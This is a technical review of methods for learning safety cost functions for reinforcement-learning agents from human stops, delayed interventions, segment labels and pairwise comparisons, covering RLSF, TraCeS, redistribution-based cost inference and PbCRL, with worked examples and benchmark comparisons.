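Suppose that in ten steps the agent is certain to hit a hazard with a cost of 1, and that nothing else will go wrong. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the expected cost is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, and the probability that the observer stops the agent at this step is about 10%. For an observer with γ = 0.98, who looks much further ahead, the probability is 56%. At the moment of contact it is 63% for both, so the model allows for observers who fail to react. Because observers may also stop the agent before contact, a stop doesn't mark the exact location of the hazard, and the learning algorithm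 has to infer from many stops which states the observer was worried about.

To test this, Poletti and colleagues trained an agent in Safety Gym with a simulated observer that followed the formula. After 100 rounds of ten signals each, the agent earned about five times as much reward as the best of three agents that had trained only to reach the goal. This shows that the algorithm can learn from observers who behave as the formula assumes.

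They then asked 100 volunteers to watch nine recordings of an agent and report whether they would stop it, and at which step. The published comparison covers four of the recordings. In three, the median answer was close to the formula's prediction for at least one of the four values of γ that the researchers tried. This is encouraging, but trying four values made a match more likely. The volunteers answered after watching each recording, so the study measured their judgment of danger rather than their reaction time.

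Later work still treats stopping a run as about the least one can ask of an observer. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people's only task is to end a run when it becomes unsafe, which the paper calls simpler than taking control. The method uses their stops to calibrate a warning system that is guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of the policy's future errors.

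### Late, missing and discontinued feedback

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tried to simulate a more realistic observer with a program that could give only positive or negative feedback, often gave it late, sometimes gave none, and eventually stopped. The feedback was positive when a move brought an agent closer to its goal in a small maze or taxi game, so it concerned progress and not safety. Still, a person watching for danger will have the same weaknesses.

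In the simulation, 30% of responses arrived immediately, 60% came one step late and 10% came two steps late. An algorithm that ignores the delay therefore attaches most responses to the wrong action. Adding immediate feedback to the reward sped up learning, but with delayed feedback the agent did about as well as one that received none. Less frequent feedback also slowed learning. When the observer left after 30 runs, an agent that relied on feedback alone stopped improving.

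The DQN-TAMER algorithm performed better. It spreads each response over the last few steps and learns the observer's approval separately from the reward. It also gradually reduces the weight on approval, so the agent depends mainly on the reward by the time the observer leaves. Reducing the weight makes sense when the feedback and the reward point to the same goal. But a learned cost function has to keep its full weight after the observer leaves, because the reward contains no information about danger and the agent would otherwise drift back to unsafe behaviour.

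The only real person in the study took part in a demonstration. Software read the person's facial expressions through a camera while a small robot car explored a maze, and a happy face counted as approval. The software misread about 15% of expressions, but the car still learned the maze.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied delay with human experts who supervised a car in a traffic simulator and took over when it made mistakes. The experts were sometimes late without being prompted to delay. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw the car going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. A late takeover teaches the car how to escape an emergency but not how to avoid one.

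Zhu and colleagues therefore asked the experts to grade each takeover from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that had already happened or that the expert could no longer prevent. With a cost function that used these grades, a car on a simulated motorway crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% when it only imitated the experts' corrections. An earlier method, which assumes that experts intervene promptly, failed in every run. The grades had to be reasonably accurate. When the researchers replaced them with the level of delay they had asked the experts to aim for, the failure rate rose to 58%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, with failure rates of 24% against 36% at a roundabout and 40% against 45% at a junction.

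### People don't only react to danger

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about real observers. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and could take over whenever they liked. Over 24 training runs, the researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. They used a well-trained policy to estimate how good each action was and how close the robot was to success.

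Real participants took over when the robot's progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not they took over, whereas simulated humans in this field often intervene when the robot picks a bad action. The participants' corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations of the task, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned.

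These were not safety tasks, and people might behave differently if a robot were about to hurt someone. But if takeovers like these were used as safety labels, the learned cost function would penalise a robot for being stuck as well as for being dangerous. The simplest remedy is probably to give observers one button for a stuck robot and another for a dangerous one, or to ask them afterwards why they stepped in.

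Treating a lack of intervention as approval is just as risky. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions had a large effect on how well physical robots learned. After the first few runs, its procedure had the human operator let the robot explore within safety boundaries following a severe deviation, and step in early only if such deviations kept happening. This may be good for learning, but a cost function that counted every step without an intervention as safe would mislabel many of them.

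An observer's standard can also shift during training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that whether trainers approve of an action depends partly on how the agent currently behaves. A trainer might praise a clumsy lane change early in training and criticise the same one a week later. Zhu and colleagues expect a related effect, that observers will come to trust an improving policy and wait longer before stepping in. Old and new labels may then differ for identical behaviour, which is a problem for an algorithm that refits its cost function to all the data it has collected.

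Scripts that stand in for people usually leave all this out, and the omission can change which algorithm looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their performance with real participants, then with each of three kinds of simulated human. The simulated human that intervenes when progress stalls produced the same ranking as the real participants, while the others, including one that reacts to bad actions, matched it less closely. The comparison used only four participants and two tasks, but few researchers check at all. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 that learn from human preferences, which found that fewer than half had been tried on anyone other than their authors. In the paper's own study with eight people, participants often gave different ratings to runs with similar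 scores, which a script that uses only the score can't do.

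## How does one label on a stretch of behaviour become a cost for each step?

A passenger who marks a ten-second overtake as unsafe hasn't said which moment of it was dangerous. PPO-Lagrangian needs a cost for every step, so the algorithm has to infer which steps caused the label, a problem called credit assignment. Chirra and colleagues handle it with a shortcut in Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). It makes training stable but tends to mark safe steps as unsafe, sometimes so many that the agent barely does its task.

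### What the label means

In RLSF, the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The evaluator could instead require several unsafe steps, or use their own judgment about the segment as a whole. Chirra and colleagues rejected both alternatives because they expected people to apply them less consistently.

Under this rule, a safe label gives much more information than an unsafe one. A safe label on a 500-step run means that all 500 steps were safe, while an unsafe label means only that at least one was unsafe.

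RLSF also assumes that every combination of state and action has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the learned function can't rank dangers by severity.

### Why the obvious method fails on long segments

The cost function starts as a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs p, the estimated probability that this step is safe. A segment is safe only if all of its steps are, so the probability that a segment of k steps is safe is the product

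p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

The standard way to train such a network is to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means minimizing a loss to which each safe segment adds −log(p₁p₂…pₖ) and each unsafe segment adds −log(1 − p₁p₂…pₖ).

This works well on short segments. Suppose a three-step segment is labelled unsafe, and the network currently gives its steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 of being safe. The product is 0.405. The slope of the loss is 1.36 for the third step's probability and 0.76 for each of the others. The loss therefore pushes down hardest on the step that already looked least safe, which seems right.

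If the network rates each step of a 1,000-step segment as 99% safe, the product is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. The network therefore predicts that the segment is almost certainly unsafe, even though it rates every step as almost certainly safe. An unsafe label matches that prediction, so it changes almost nothing. The slope is about 0.00004 for each step, compared with 9.6 in a ten-step segment with the same probabilities. An untrained network that rates each of the 1,000 steps as 50% safe gives a product of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning.

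The opposite problem appears when the probabilities get very close to 1, which is where the safe labels push them. If each of a thousand steps has a probability of 0.999999, the product is about 0.999, and an unsafe label produces a slope of about 1,000 at every step. When Chirra and colleagues tried a few updates with this loss on labels for whole runs, the gradients, which determine the size of each adjustment to the network, soon vanished or exploded.

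### Giving every step its segment's label

RLSF replaces 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), the probability that every step is unsafe. In effect, the algorithm applies a segment's unsafe label to every step in it.

The logarithm now turns both products into sums, with one term for each step:

loss = −Σ log p (over steps in safe segments) − Σ log(1 − p) (over steps in unsafe segments).

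Chirra and colleagues call this the surrogate loss. It never multiplies the probabilities together, so a long segment no longer causes numerical trouble. The problem is now ordinary classification. The computer stores each state-action pair with the label of its segment, draws random batches from this collection, and trains the network to predict the labels.

Most unsafe segments contain many safe steps, so many of these labels are wrong. Chirra and colleagues explain in their conference slides that the method can still work because an unsafe step is always labelled "unsafe", while a safe step is sometimes labelled "safe" and sometimes "unsafe", depending on whether its segment also contains an unsafe step. With enough data, the two kinds of step should become distinguishable.

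The surrogate loss is never smaller than the exact loss, because "at least one step is unsafe" is always at least as probable as "all steps are unsafe". A network with a low surrogate loss therefore also has a low exact loss, but the network that minimises the surrogate may not be the one that fits the labels best.

The surrogate also no longer divides blame sensibly among the steps. In the three-step example, it pushes down on the doubtful step with a slope of 2 and on each of the two safe-looking steps with a slope of 10. The safety estimates for those two steps can recover only if the steps also appear in safe segments elsewhere in the data.

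How often they turn up there determines the result. For a given state and action, let d_g be the number of appearances in safe segments and d_b the number in unsafe segments (the letters stand for good and bad). Their contribution to the loss is −d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate,

p = d_g / (d_g + d_b),

which is the share of appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF then assigns a cost of 1 if p is below one half and a cost of 0 otherwise.

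### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has labelled ten segments of driving, six as safe and four as unsafe. The segments contain only three kinds of state, and each kind occurs at most once per segment.

| State | True cost | Safe segments with it | Unsafe segments with it | Estimated p | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising in an empty lane | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 0 |
| Pulling out to overtake, with plenty of room | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 |
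| Cutting in too close | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0/4 = 0 | 1 |

The learned function correctly treats cruising as safe, since it appeared in two unsafe segments but in many more safe ones, and correctly penalises cutting in. Pulling out is harmless, but the function penalises it too because this car usually pulls out shortly before it cuts in too close. Chirra and colleagues call this tendency to mark safe states as unsafe an overestimation bias.

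The labels contain enough information to avoid the mistake. Pulling out appeared in one safe segment, and a safe segment can't contain an unsafe step, so pulling out must be safe. Minimizing the exact loss would give the same result, because the loss falls to zero when p is 1 for cruising and pulling out and 0 for cutting in. Those values predict all ten labels correctly. The error in the table comes from the surrogate, which is used because, unlike the exact loss, it can handle long segments.

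More data from the same policy may not improve the estimate. If the car fails at three of every four overtakes, a thousand segments will give roughly the same ratio of safe to unsafe as ten. The estimate improves when the policy does, because good overtakes put the same state into safe segments. In this example, two more good overtakes would be enough, since three safe segments and three unsafe ones give p = 0.5 and a learned cost of 0.

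Shorter segments reduce the bias more directly. If the evaluator labelled every second separately, pulling out and cutting in would usually fall into different segments, so pulling out would be labelled safe. The bias is guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

Chirra and colleagues state in their slides that the method assumes each safe state receives a safe label at least once. The table shows that one safe label isn't always enough to mark a state as safe when the threshold is one half. With perfect labels the threshold could be much lower, because an unsafe state has p = 0 and any threshold above zero would mark it as unsafe. A threshold of 0.2 would mark the overtaking car as safe. But it would also mark a dangerous state as safe if the evaluator missed the danger once in every four or five segments, so a lower threshold needs accurate labels.

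### A policy that is safe under the learned cost

In the table, no learned cost is lower than the true one, and Chirra and colleagues prove that this holds in general under certain assumptions. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its p is 0 and its learned cost is 1. A safe step has a true cost of 0, and its learned cost can't be lower. The learned total over a run is therefore at least as large as the true total, so any policy that stays within the cost limit under the learned function also does so under the true one.

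The difference between the two totals is the expected number of safe steps that the learned function penalises. Suppose a policy's average run consists of 85 steps of cruising, 12 of pulling out and 3 of cutting in. Its true cost is 3, but its learned cost is 15 because the learned function also penalises pulling out, so the bias is 12. If the cost limit is 10, the car is within it. But PPO-Lagrangian uses the learned cost, which exceeds the limit, so it keeps raising λ until the car overtakes less. This makes the driving slower, and safer than the limit requires.

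The proof requires labels without errors, because a single missed violation would put an unsafe step into a safe segment and break the argument. The proof also requires every state and action to appear in the labelled data, because d_g and d_b are both zero for a missing pair and the estimate is undefined. No finite set of recordings can include every position and speed of a car. The network fills the gaps by generalising from similar states, and it may predict "safe" for a danger that no evaluator has labelled. The proof also assumes that the network reaches the optimum, which training doesn't guarantee.

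The proof applies only to an ideal table of counts. It gives good reason to expect the learned function to err towards caution, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular trained policy is safe.

### How long can a segment be?

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. In the main experiments, a segment was either an entire run or a single step.

In seven tasks, the evaluator gave one label to each whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps. These were the two Circle tasks, three running tasks with a speed limit, a pendulum on a cart, and a swimming robot that had to stay out of part of its world. The four Goal and Push tasks and all three driving scenarios needed a label for every step.

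In Goal and Push, the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so a 1,000-step run would be labelled unsafe because of a few contacts, even though its other steps were harmless. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of a contact, about 95% of ten-step segments would be free of contacts, but fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs would be. With one label per run, nearly every safe state would appear almost only in runs labelled unsafe, and the learned function would penalise them all.

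Whether one label is enough for a whole run also depends on the cost limit. Circle has a limit of zero, so a run meets it only if it has no violations, which is exactly what one label on the whole run records. Goal has a limit of 40. A policy that uses most of this allowance is acceptable, but nearly all its runs would be labelled unsafe, just like those of a policy that hits 200 obstacles.

At the start of training in the driving scenarios, the policy drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe. With no safe segments, d_g is zero everywhere, and nothing separates the dangerous steps from the rest.

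Chirra and colleagues also varied the segment length. With long segments, the overestimation was considerably larger on Point Goal than on Point Circle, and performance dropped significantly. (Point and Car are the names of the simulated robots.)

The problem also arises without the surrogate loss. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) fits the product of the step probabilities directly to the labels, with a minimum value for each factor to keep the calculation stable. Its labels arrive at checkpoints during a run, and when the checkpoints were further apart, the method had more trouble telling steps that cause a violation from steps that merely accompany one. The effect was strongest for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, which lost a substantial part of its reward.

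When a segment is one step long, there is no credit to assign, and the surrogate loss is identical to the exact one. The driving results therefore test whether a learned cost function can make a car drive safely, but provide no evidence that RLSF can divide a label on a long stretch of driving into costs for each step. This is unfortunate because driving is the paper's example of a task for which nobody can write the cost function, and a person can hardly label every step of thousands of drives.

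### What the experiments found

A script generated all the labels from the true cost. Chirra and colleagues trained each policy with six random seeds and compared RLSF's average performance with the best single run of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost. Although comparing an average with a best run favours PPO-Lagrangian, RLSF reached roughly 80% of that run's performance in 7 of the 11 benchmark tasks.

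The results on the four obstacle tasks were mixed:

| Task | Cost limit | Reward with true cost (best run) | Reward with RLSF (average) | Cost with true cost (best run) | Cost with RLSF (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.16 | 24.65 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.37 | 24.28 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.00 | 2.68 | 26.1 | 30.5 |
| Car Push | 35 | 3.07 | 1.54 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

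Car Goal was the only one of these four tasks on which RLSF exceeded the limit. The best run with the true cost exceeded it by slightly more, so the learned cost function is probably not the cause.

On the Push tasks, RLSF's reward was only about half that of PPO-Lagrangian's best run. Overestimation from long segments can't be the cause, because these tasks had a label for every step and RLSF's cost was higher than the best run's. The network may have made other errors, or the policy may have been hard to train. Another algorithm with access to the true cost got a reward of 10.84 on Point Push, so PPO-Lagrangian's best run was far from the best possible result.

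On one of the running tasks, where each run received a single label, RLSF earned 2,783, compared with 2,947 for the best run. It broke the speed limit in 0.05% of steps, while the best run did so in 0.16%. One would expect both of RLSF's figures to be lower if its learned cost function were slightly too strict.

Two rival methods, which don't learn a cost for each step, did worse than RLSF. Both train the agent to imitate runs labelled good and to avoid behaving as it did in runs labelled bad. On Point Goal they earned rewards of 1.61 and 10.86, and the second had a safety cost of 52.8, well over the limit. They had labels for every run, whereas RLSF requested labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar states.

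The driving scenarios were a blocked road, a lane change, and an overtake on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. RLSF's violation rate was comparable to that of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and much lower than that of ordinary PPO. The ordinary PPO agent drove unsafely even though its reward included a penalty of 100 for a collision and smaller penalties for leaving the road, driving backwards or straying from the centre of the lane. This supports using a separate cost function.

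Chirra and colleagues also plotted the learned cost against the true cost during training. On Point Goal, with a label for every step, the two were close once there was enough data. On Point Circle, with one label per run, the learned cost was slightly too high.

### Other researchers found much more caution

When Li and colleagues ran the published RLSF code as a comparison for their own method, the agents were far too cautious on navigation tasks. On Goal, with a cost limit of 20, RLSF earned a reward of 5.78 at a cost of 8.2, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost earned 23.50. On Button, in which a robot must press the right button and avoid moving obstacles, the limit was 40. RLSF earned −2.01 at a cost of 4.3, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 8.96. The learned cost stayed high throughout training while the true cost was low, which Li and colleagues attribute to overestimation from segment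 labels.

This seems to contradict the Point Goal result, where RLSF came within 6% of the best run. The most likely explanation is a difference in labels. Li and colleagues describe RLSF as learning from labels on segments, and they allowed each method 20,000 queries in total, whereas Chirra and colleagues had labelled each step of about 7,900 runs. If so, RLSF works well on Goal with millions of single-step labels and poorly with 20,000 queries, a number that a team of people could answer. Li and colleagues also had less reason to tune RLSF than their own method, and their labels came from a script too.

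Low and colleagues compared RLSF with their own method on eight tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. RLSF's average cost was only 1.6 and 2.6 on the two Point Circle tasks, and 0.3 on Walker2d. The effect of this caution on reward varied a lot. RLSF earned a third less reward than PPO-Lagrangian using the true cost on Ant, a four-legged running robot, but slightly more on Walker2d.

One of the two Car Circle tasks had the opposite result, with an average cost of 33.8. The standard deviation over eight seeds was 41.7, so some of the policies must have been far over the limit. The labels may explain this. Low and colleagues used a script that labelled a run every 20 steps, and the label was "safe" as long as the total cost so far was below 25. A run could therefore contain 24 unsafe steps and still be labelled safe. RLSF's proof assumes that a single unsafe step makes the label "unsafe", so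 it doesn't apply to this experiment.

Low and colleagues also ran a small test with labels from a real person, which is rare for RLSF. A human annotator watched a simulated two-legged runner and marked each run in which it fell over within 150 steps. The agent received no reward for running, so it learned only from these labels. After 100 labelled runs per seed, the agent trained with RLSF stayed upright in 15 of 30 test runs, compared with 20 of 30 for their own method. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. A fall is also much easier to recognise than an aggressive lane change.

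### Why overestimates persist

Labelling continues throughout training, and this corrects one kind of mistake in the cost function much better than the other.

Suppose the function wrongly assigns a cost of 0 to cutting in. Training then doesn't penalise the policy for cutting in, so the policy will do it often. The evaluator labels those runs unsafe, and the next update raises the cost of cutting in.

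Suppose the function wrongly gives pulling out a cost of 1. The policy then learns to stay in its lane, so the new recordings contain few overtakes and the evaluator has little chance to label a good one as safe. In the worked example, two more safe overtakes were enough to correct the mistake, but the wrong cost makes the policy less likely to attempt them. The policy picks actions partly at random, so it will still pull out occasionally, but correction may be slow. Overtaking is also already familiar, and RLSF sends only unfamiliar runs to the evaluator, which could slow correction further.

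Chirra and colleagues suggest this feedback loop as one reason their policies became overly conservative when the algorithm could store feedback on only 100,000 steps, or about two rounds of data collection. They suspect that the network forgot what it had learned from the discarded labels and so became less accurate about which regions were unsafe. Where it overestimated the danger, the policy would have stayed away and never collected the labels that could have corrected the error. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the result and suggests keeping all the labels if memory allows.

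This asymmetry is good for safety because the errors that training tends to expose are the dangerous ones, although the agent has to behave unsafely to expose them.

### Raising the cost limit

If the learned cost is too high by a known amount b, the obvious correction is to raise the cost limit by b. In the driving example, the limit would rise from 10 to 22, and the policy with a true cost of 3 and a learned cost of 15 would no longer be penalised.

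Nobody knows b before training, so Chirra and colleagues tried adding a constant δ instead. They tested several values on Car Circle, where the overestimation was relatively large. Performance improved, and larger values worked better. But the guarantee holds only if δ is no greater than b, and δ must also be tuned, which is hard outside a benchmark because the true cost is unknown.

Another difficulty is that b depends on the policy. It counts the safe steps that the learned function penalises, so b is zero for a policy that never visits those states. Suppose a second car never pulls out with plenty of room but spends 20 steps of each run too close to other traffic. Its learned cost and true cost are both 20, so it passes under the raised limit of 22, even though its true cost is twice the original limit. The adjustment that was right for the first policy permits a dangerous one, and training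 may well produce it if tailgating saves time.

An engineer could instead estimate the bias after training. The evaluator would label every step in a few of the finished policy's runs, and the engineer would count the safe steps that the learned function penalises. If there are 12 per run on average, the engineer could reasonably raise the limit by somewhat less than 12 and continue training. The new policy will have a different bias, so the engineer would need to measure it again before relying on the result.

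## What if the cost limit is unknown, or the evaluator only stops or compares runs?

RLSF needs labels on segments and a known cost limit, and often one of these is missing. A passenger may know that a drive became unacceptable without knowing how many risky moments they would have tolerated. An emergency switch records only a single stop. Some people find it easier to say which of two drives was more dangerous than to judge either one alone. Three newer methods, TraCeS, Redistribution-based Cost Inference and PbCRL, handle these cases.

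### Learning without a cost limit

Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed, but leaving the lane at high speed on a clear road is not. Neither the cost of leaving the lane nor the limit on how much a car may do so is fixed. In their method, TraCeS, the evaluator therefore judges only whether a run has stayed acceptable so far, either once at the end or at several checkpoints. If the run was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, it became unacceptable somewhere between steps 21 and 40.

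TraCeS assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. This is true of crashes and used-up allowances, but not of a passenger who is alarmed after two minutes and decides by the end that the drive was fine.

A neural network reads the run step by step and estimates Pₜ, the probability that the run is still acceptable after step t. Under the assumption, Pₜ can only fall or stay the same, so it is a product of factors between 0 and 1:

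Pₜ = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₜ, where fₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ and P₀ = 1.

The cost of step t is −log fₜ. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has a factor of 1 and costs nothing.

Suppose the estimates over four steps of an overtake are 0.98, 0.97, 0.49 and 0.48. The factors are about 0.98, 0.99, 0.51 and 0.98, so the costs are 0.02, 0.01, 0.68 and 0.02. Nearly all the cost falls on the third step, when the car cut in. The total is 0.73, which is −log 0.48.

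RLSF also starts from a product of probabilities, but its network takes only the current state and action as input. The TraCeS network keeps a summary of the run so far, because the same risky step may be tolerable early in a run but put it over the limit later. The policy also receives this summary, so it can learn to drive more carefully as its allowance runs out.

In the experiments, the learned costs tended to peak near the step at which the hidden total crossed the limit. This pattern is useful for training but doesn't match the true costs, because every unsafe step in these benchmarks has a true cost of 1, and the step that uses up the allowance is no more dangerous than the first. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as a surrogate and don't claim to recover the hidden ones.

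### A pass rate instead of a limit

The designer still has to choose how safe the policy should be. In TraCeS, the designer does this by setting q, the share of runs that must be acceptable. Low and colleagues usually set q to 0.9. It is easier to choose than a cost limit because it means the same thing on every task.

PPO-Lagrangian can't use this requirement directly, because it needs a cost that adds up over the steps. TraCeS therefore requires that

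average total cost ≤ −log q,

which for q = 0.9 gives a limit of 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average. Any policy that meets this limit therefore also has an average predicted probability of at least 0.9.

The converse isn't true. Suppose nine runs each have a 0.99 probability of being acceptable and a tenth has 0.2. The average probability is 0.91, which is good enough, but the average cost is 0.17, so training keeps making the policy more cautious. The difference grows as the network becomes more confident. If it gives every failed run a probability of 0.001, each failure has a cost of 6.9, and a limit of 0.105 allows failures in only about 1.5% of runs.

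This may be why the results changed little when Low and colleagues varied q between 0.8 and 0.99. With q at 0.5, the average true cost exceeded the hidden limit on all four tasks they tried.

### How well does TraCeS work?

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. A script that knew the true cost and the limit of 25 labelled the selected runs every 5 or 20 steps. TraCeS finished with an average cost below the limit on all 12 tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost exceeded it on five. TraCeS often earned less reward, for example 13% less on Ant and 21% less on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

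A simpler network that estimated the cost and the limit separately exceeded 25 on seven tasks. Low and colleagues suggest this happened because the labels depend only on whether the total cost is below the limit. Adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels can't determine either one.

TraCeS's network learned from a separate set of labelled recordings before the agent started training. Without this pretraining, the policies still stayed below the limit on the four tasks tested, but earned less reward. Labelling at checkpoints mattered more than pretraining. With 5,000 labelled runs but only one label at the end of each, TraCeS exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, and its average cost on HalfCheetah was 50.8. A single label may therefore be too little feedback for a long run such as a drive.

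### Spreading one stop over earlier steps

Redistribution-based Cost Inference, which Gelo and colleagues used on recorded highway drives and robot-arm movements, works with even less information. It uses a fixed set of recordings, so nobody can label new runs as the policy changes. The last step of a stopped run has a cost of 1, and every other step in the data has a cost of 0.

The method trains a network to predict, after each step, whether the run will end in a stop. If Fₜ is the prediction after step t, and F₀ = 0, the new cost of the step is

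cₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁.

The last step also receives a correction, which is the actual outcome (1 for a stop, 0 otherwise) minus the final prediction. Here are two made-up runs of five steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped run, prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| Stopped run, new cost | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Safe run, prediction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
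| Safe run, new cost | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The totals match the original labels. Each prediction enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the predictions cancel and only the outcome remains. This works however bad the predictions are. For example, a network that always predicted 0 would put the whole cost back on the last step.

Each run's total cost stays the same, so each policy's expected total cost does too. The same policies therefore satisfy the cost limit, and the same one is best. This is exact only if later steps count in full; with discounting, a cost that moves to an earlier step counts slightly more. The benefit is that the cost critic, the network that predicts future cost, now has a signal to learn from throughout the run.

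Some of the new costs are negative. In the safe run, the car got a positive cost for entering danger at step 2, then a negative cost that cancelled it when the car got out. The car can't gain by repeating this, because the costs of a safe run always add up to zero.

The cost limit also becomes easier to interpret. Each stopped run has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is the share of runs that end in a stop. With a strict limit, the highway car kept a large distance from other traffic and eventually left the highway. With a looser limit, it kept moving forward at a safe distance.

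Gelo and colleagues trained policies with several cost limits and, for each method, reported the policy with the fewest violations. This compares the methods fairly, but finding that policy outside a simulator could mean letting unsafe policies drive. They found no statistically significant loss of reward compared with a policy that ignored safety, but with so few training runs, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

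### Why the new costs don't identify causes

Gelo and colleagues warn that their method captures statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations but not necessarily the actions that caused them. The prediction rises whenever something makes a stop more likely. If a lorry swerves in front of the car, the prediction jumps, and the method assigns the cost to whatever the car was doing at that moment, even if it was driving perfectly.

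The result can be worse when the recordings leave something out. Suppose the drivers braked hard whenever they saw a pedestrian, and the car's sensors didn't record pedestrians. Hard braking would then be common just before a stop, so the network would predict a stop when the brakes went on. It would assign the cost to braking, and a policy trained on these costs might learn not to brake.

The guarantee doesn't help here because it covers only the total cost of a run, not how that cost is divided among the steps. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help either, since braking would still predict stops. The network would need data on the pedestrians, or recordings in which someone braked for other reasons.

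### Learning from comparisons

PbCRL (preference-based constrained reinforcement learning), the method of Li and colleagues, learns from pairs of runs. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. If runs A and B have learned costs C_A and C_B, the probability that the evaluator prefers A as the safer one is

σ(C_B − C_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

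The probability is σ(2) ≈ 88% for costs of 1 and 3, and also for costs of 11 and 13, because it depends only on the difference between the costs. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine how much cost is acceptable.

For this reason, PbCRL also uses a safe-or-unsafe label for each run. It treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set to 0. A safe run should have a negative learned cost and an unsafe run a positive one. The evaluator doesn't have to state the limit as a number but does need a consistent idea of where it lies. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy to keep its average learned cost at or below 0.

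### A correct ranking can still understate the danger

In many safety problems, a few runs are far worse than the rest. A robot that has hit one obstacle, for example, is often in a position to hit several more. Statisticians call such a distribution of costs heavy-tailed, and its average depends strongly on the few worst runs.

Suppose the true cost limit is 20 and a policy produces four runs with costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90. The average is 30, so the policy is unsafe. The table shows how far each run's cost is from the limit and two sets of costs that a network might learn.

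| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost minus the limit | −15 | −10 | −5 | +70 | +10 |
| Learned cost, standard model | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Learned cost, with a dead zone | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +0.15 |

The standard model puts all four runs in the right order and on the correct side of zero. But the average of its predicted costs is negative, so PPO-Lagrangian would accept the policy. Once run 4 is clearly the worst, raising its predicted cost further hardly improves the fit to the labels.

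In principle, comparisons can show how much more dangerous one run is than another. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose inconsistently when two runs are about equally dangerous and consistently when one is much worse, so the rate of inconsistency indicates the size of the difference. If an evaluator always picks the safer run, the choices show only which run is safer.

### A dead zone for unsafe runs

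PbCRL's answer is to demand more of the unsafe runs. In the standard model, an unsafe run with learned cost C adds −log σ(C) to the loss. PbCRL replaces this with

−log σ(C − δ),

where δ is a positive number. This shifts the loss by δ, so an unsafe run needs a learned cost that is higher by δ to bring its loss down to the same level. Li and colleagues call the region between 0 and δ the dead zone. The loss for safe runs stays the same.

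In the standard model, the upward pressure on run 4's learned cost of 1.5 is σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18. With δ = 1, it is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, about twice as strong. If the stronger pressure raises the learned cost by 1, as in the last row of the table, the average becomes positive, and PPO-Lagrangian correctly treats the policy as unsafe.

Another term in the loss encourages the learned costs to vary between runs, because a policy has little to learn from a nearly flat cost function. On the Goal task, removing this term lowered the final reward from 23.4 to 20.7. Giving it ten times the usual weight lowered the reward to 6.5.

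Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with the standard Bradley-Terry model on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PbCRL's average cost was below the limit on all six, while the standard model exceeded the limit on five. The differences were largest on the navigation tasks:

| Task | Cost limit | Cost, standard model | Cost, PbCRL | Reward, PbCRL | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian with true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
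| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
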